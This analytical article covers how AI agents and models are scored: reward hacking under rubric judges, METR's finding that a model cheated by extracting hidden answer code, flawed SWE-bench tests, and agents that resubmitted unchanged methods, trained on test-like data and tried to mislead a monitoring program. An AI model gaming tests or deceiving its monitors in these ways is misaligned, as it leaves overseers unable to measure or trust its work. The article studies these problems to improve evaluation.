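*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that changing a rubric may reduce hacking but does not reveal it. It describes a test system in which researchers build a known bias into the judge so that they can see when the model starts to exploit it. This is useful for studying known tricks, but it does not show which new ones a model will find.

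Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers given the rubric, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as the model learned the rubric. It usually stopped shrinking at about the time the stronger judges' scores stopped rising, while the training judge's scores kept rising. Researchers can use this sign to decide when to stop training. But it compares the model only with the rubric, so it cannot show that the rubric left out accuracy.

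To detect that kind of fault, researchers need an outside standard, such as the stronger judges or people who read the answers without a rubric, and they have to keep it out of the training. Yang and colleagues had a stronger judge grade the model every 20 steps but never used its scores as rewards. However, if researchers use those scores to choose which of 30 saved versions of the model to release, they will tend to pick one that the judge happened to overrate. They should then test the chosen version on new questions, preferably with a different judge.

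## AI agents on fixed tests and open research questions

Researchers who keep a test out of a model's training still have to decide what counts as passing. They usually decide before running the test, but in 2026 some had reason to question their scoring rules after seeing the results.

### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026), a nonprofit group that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The time horizon is not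 how long the model itself can keep running, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it also calculated the results of treating them differently.

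| Runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks. Without cheating, it solves 4 and fails 4, and it passes the other 12 by cheating. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the tester discards those runs, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success.

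METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. The first depends on how much of the cheating METR detected, and METR thinks the amount of cheating depends partly on how it words the instructions. A run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. The interval in the second row extends to more than five years of full-time work because discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The third figure is far longer than the longest tasks in the test.

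METR kept its criterion that the model should solve the task within the rules. Counting cheating as success would have replaced that criterion with merely passing the test. Discarding the runs with cheating would have kept the criterion but changed the measure. METR had its usual rule before it tested this model, and it published all three figures, so readers can see how much the result depends on how those runs are treated.

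METR does not sell models, but OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied.

### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI found a different flaw in two widely used programming benchmarks. Each task in the original *SWE-bench* comes from a bug reported in an open-source program. The model receives the bug report and the code, and writes a fix. A fix succeeds if it passes the tests that came with the programmers' own fix, so the criteria were set before any model tried the task.

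In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of these problems and kept 500, which it called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, on 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a model could write a good repair and still fail because it had given the function a different name.

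If all 82 problems were impossible, no model could honestly score more than 83.6 per cent, and the best score was already 80.9. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a detail missing from the report, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered this detail from the program's release notes.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Models were already passing 80.3 per cent of the 731 tasks, so at least 10 per cent must be both broken and passed. Some tests were so lax that an incomplete repair could pass, and in other cases a model may have guessed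 or remembered an unstated requirement.

In both audits, OpenAI kept the criterion that a repair should fix the reported fault without breaking anything else, but rejected the tests as a measure of it. OpenAI had a stake in the result because it publishes its own models' scores on these tests, and the first audit looked only at problems that one of its models often failed. If a model passes 60 of 100 problems, but the tests wrongly reject 10 good repairs and wrongly accept 10 bad ones, its true score is still 60. An auditor who examines only the failures will correct only the wrong rejections and raise the score to 70.

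However, OpenAI gave up both tests instead of adjusting its scores in this way, and it published evidence that its own model had memorized some of the answers. Anyone can also check that the fault report does not mention `get_annotation`. In the second audit, the engineers did look for lax tests, and they found them in 9.4 per cent of the tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, an outside organization that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the programs' histories.

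### Training methods with a score

Programmers had already repaired the faults in SWE-bench, so each had a known solution. Researchers can sometimes decide how to score answers in advance even when nobody knows the right one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to find training methods that would make small language models behave better. They studied ten kinds of bad behaviour, including lying under pressure, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each kind, they chose three to five tests before the agents started, and checked about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each test by hand.

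Five agents, all running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, used it to train the small model for about half an hour, received a score, and then tried something else. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

share = (new result − old result) / (1 − old result)

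A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 on a test with a maximum of 1 has achieved a 0.6 share of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues calculated the overall score as the geometric mean of these shares, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. Shares of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.6, while shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 give 0, although their ordinary average is 0.6. An agent that made no improvement on one test therefore could not make up for it on the others.

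The agents knew each test's name, what it measured and the untrained model's score, but they never saw the questions. They also knew there would be a further test, but not which one. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method. The system then locked the paper so the agent could not change its reasons after seeing the score.

For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the further test. The selected methods also reduced almost all the behaviours in simulated conversations. Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. But the researchers could not improve their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and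 was probably partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues point out both differences and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

### What the score let through

Chen and colleagues also required a method to leave the model's general abilities intact, and rejected it if the model became clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. However, they tested instruction-following with only 200 prompts, so a model's score could fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before they would reject the method. The reported methods lowered this score for all ten behaviours, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

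Chen and colleagues note that each fall is small enough to be chance, but the ten falls together are harder to dismiss. If the training had no effect and each score was as likely to rise as to fall, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. Although the results are not fully independent, since they share the same prompts, the models probably did get worse at following instructions. The researchers correctly applied a rule that was in place beforehand, but it was too weak to detect the decline.

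The agents also tried to cheat. A monitoring program, which ran on the same model as the agents, flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods and may have missed others. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five runs will on average be about 3.5 points too high. Ten of the methods used training data that imitated a test, and in eight cases the agent tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. Some methods were flagged for more than one reason. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its behaviour, and none was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported.

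### Papers judged by the people who had asked the question

Chen and colleagues could score the agents because tests for these behaviours already existed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that had no such tests. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the agents' answers, a method they call a *shadow evaluation*. The agents could not look up the papers' findings, which were not yet public.

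For one question, the agent had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patients' records. The alarm had to go off when new data made the predictions less accurate. The other question was whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by adjusting the model's parameters.

The agents again ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and more money for experiments. The researchers graded the resulting papers on a form modelled on the one used by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with marks out of four for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and an overall mark out of six. The agents knew how their papers would be graded and could ask other AI systems to review their drafts. The paper on alarms got an overall mark of 1 and the one on personality got 2, so the researchers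 rejected both.

The first agent tried several signals from inside the prediction model, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The agent had in effect changed its aim from building the requested kind of alarm to showing that nobody could build one. Laudan thought scientists should give up an aim if they have good reason to think it impossible, but a few failed attempts are not a good reason.

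The second agent picked five traits by hand, including "formal" and "cheerful". It trained models on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. The reviewer, David Africa, objected that this measure might be circular, since a model could learn the words without acquiring the trait.

Neither of these faults is listed on the form. It has only a vague criterion of quality that covers them, and the reviewers decided what quality required in these cases after reading the papers. They also had a stake, because each had spent months on his own answer to the same question. Africa added in a side comment that the agent's paper "misses the point of our paper", though the agent had never seen that paper. He said he would not put this in a review, but another author might have marked the agent's paper down for it.

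There is some evidence that the main objections did not come from the authors' preference for their own work. The agents' AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and the form, also objected that the traits were hand-picked and that failing with six signals did not prove the general claim. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding qualifications, although both had more than half their $3,000 left at the end. But the AI reviewer never had a good paper to review, so, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, it might have rejected one too.

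Africa also praised one of the agent's findings as significant. Earlier research had shown that training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect. A score for how well the agent controlled personality traits would probably not have reflected this result.

The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, so they may have expected the agents to fail. The team published the reviews and many of the records so that others can check them. They also repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had similar problems, though newer models may do better.

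### Why the same model passed one and failed the other

| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the criteria | The researchers running the study | The conference form, as the original authors interpreted it |
| When | Before the agents started | Headings before, specific objections after reading |
| What the agents saw | Names and descriptions of most of the tests, but no questions | The research question and the form, but not the original papers |
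| Feedback during the work | A score for each method | Written reviews by AI systems |
| Result | Improvement on all ten behaviours | Two rejections |

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so differences between models cannot explain the results. One possible explanation is that agents do well when they get a score after each attempt and badly when they have to judge their own progress. But the tasks also differed in other ways. Nobody asked an expert whether the agents' training methods deserved publication, and many of those methods were adapted from earlier research.

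Chen and colleagues added novelty, scored by a language model, as a criterion in two further runs. The winning methods then scored higher on novelty. In simulated conversations, the new method was much better than the original at reducing power seeking, but worse at reducing sycophancy.

A more direct test would be to repeat the alarm experiment and give the agent a score for how well each version of its alarm worked on hidden data. If it then built a good alarm, the lack of a score had probably held it back. If it still failed, it may not have had good enough ideas.

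### Learning a rubric and then freezing it

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tried to combine criteria that emerge from examples with criteria fixed beforehand. Their method, RubricForge, produces a rubric for judging whether an AI agent has done what a customer asked. In their main experiment the agents worked for a simulated shop or airline, and the researchers knew which requests had succeeded because they could compare the final database with what it should have contained. The method works like this:

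1. A language model judges some of 85 training records with a general-purpose rubric.
2. The model sees the records it misjudged, together with the correct verdicts, and rewrites the rubric.
3. It tries the new rubric on 26 other records. The program keeps the rubric if it does at least as well as the best one so far.
4. After about 200 judgements, the program freezes the best rubric and uses it on 62 new records, this time without giving the model the correct verdicts.

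This resembles Chisholm's particularism, since the program revises the criteria to fit cases whose verdicts it takes as settled. The final rubric had five criteria, including that the agent had checked the order and had actually carried out the request. On the 26 records used to choose it, the number of correct verdicts rose from 17 to 20. The 62 new records, of which 10 were successes and 52 were failures, are a fairer test:

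| | General rubric | RubricForge | Always "fail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes recognized (of 10) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Failures wrongly passed (of 52) | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts (of 62) | 45 | 48 | 52 |

Quinn and colleagues say that the judge wrongly passes failures about half as often with RubricForge as with the general rubric, but the number of wrongly passed failures fell by only a third, from 9 to 6. The two rubrics led to different verdicts on only three records, and the RubricForge verdict was right each time. In one, the airline's system had refused a payment, yet the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. If the rubrics were equally good, one of them would be right in all three disagreements about a quarter of the time, so the difference could easily be luck. Even with RubricForge, six of the eight records the judge passed were failures.

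The program chose the rubric by its overall number of correct verdicts, but Quinn and colleagues treat wrongly passed failures as the main result. They reason, sensibly, that a wrong "pass" puts a faulty agent into use, while a wrong "fail" only requires another attempt. That reason would hold whichever rubric had won. A reader would still want to know whether they chose this measure before seeing the results, because a judge that failed everything would score perfectly on it. In a second experiment, with a simulated online shop, RubricForge wrongly passed 22 of 47 failures and the general rubric wrongly passed 23.

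The judge was a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of a learned rubric. The larger obstacle to using RubricForge on research is that it needs examples with reliable verdicts, including some successes. Kirgis's two main experiments produced only rejections, so a program learning from them would learn only to reject.

### Supervising research that machines do

If the fixed-criteria account is right, people who supervise AI agents doing research should put most of their effort into the tests before the agents start. They can then check many answers cheaply. Chen and colleagues scored their agents' methods automatically. They estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At the human rate, having an expert spend an eight-hour day reviewing each of the 1,601 methods would have cost about $1.9 million and taken about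 six working years.

But agents that can try hundreds of methods also have hundreds of chances to find a weakness in the scoring. A program that checks formal proofs has few such weaknesses once mathematicians have stated the theorem correctly. Tests of behaviour have many more, and both GPT-5.6 Sol and the agents that resubmitted unchanged methods exploited them.

If some criteria emerge only during the research, supervisors also need people who can recognize a merit or fault that nobody listed. Their judgement is slow and hard to check. Kirgis and colleagues report that NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same papers, and that the committees disagreed on whether to accept or reject about a quarter of them. A single expert's rejection is therefore weak evidence unless other people can assess the reasons for it, as they could with Nguyen's objection.

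Experts and agents may also overlook the same mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise. As a result, its findings could look convincing and still contain serious errors that nobody notices, even if no agent tries to deceive anyone.

Supervisors can use a score to sort the answers and have experts read some of them. The experts should read a few randomly chosen low-scoring answers as well as the highest-scoring ones. Otherwise they will never see an answer whose merits the score ignores, such as the finding about style that Africa praised. To check the experts, supervisors could have two of them review each paper separately, and could mix in human-written papers on the same question without identifying them. Supervisors can then turn any fault that the experts find but the tests missed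 into a test for the next set of agents.
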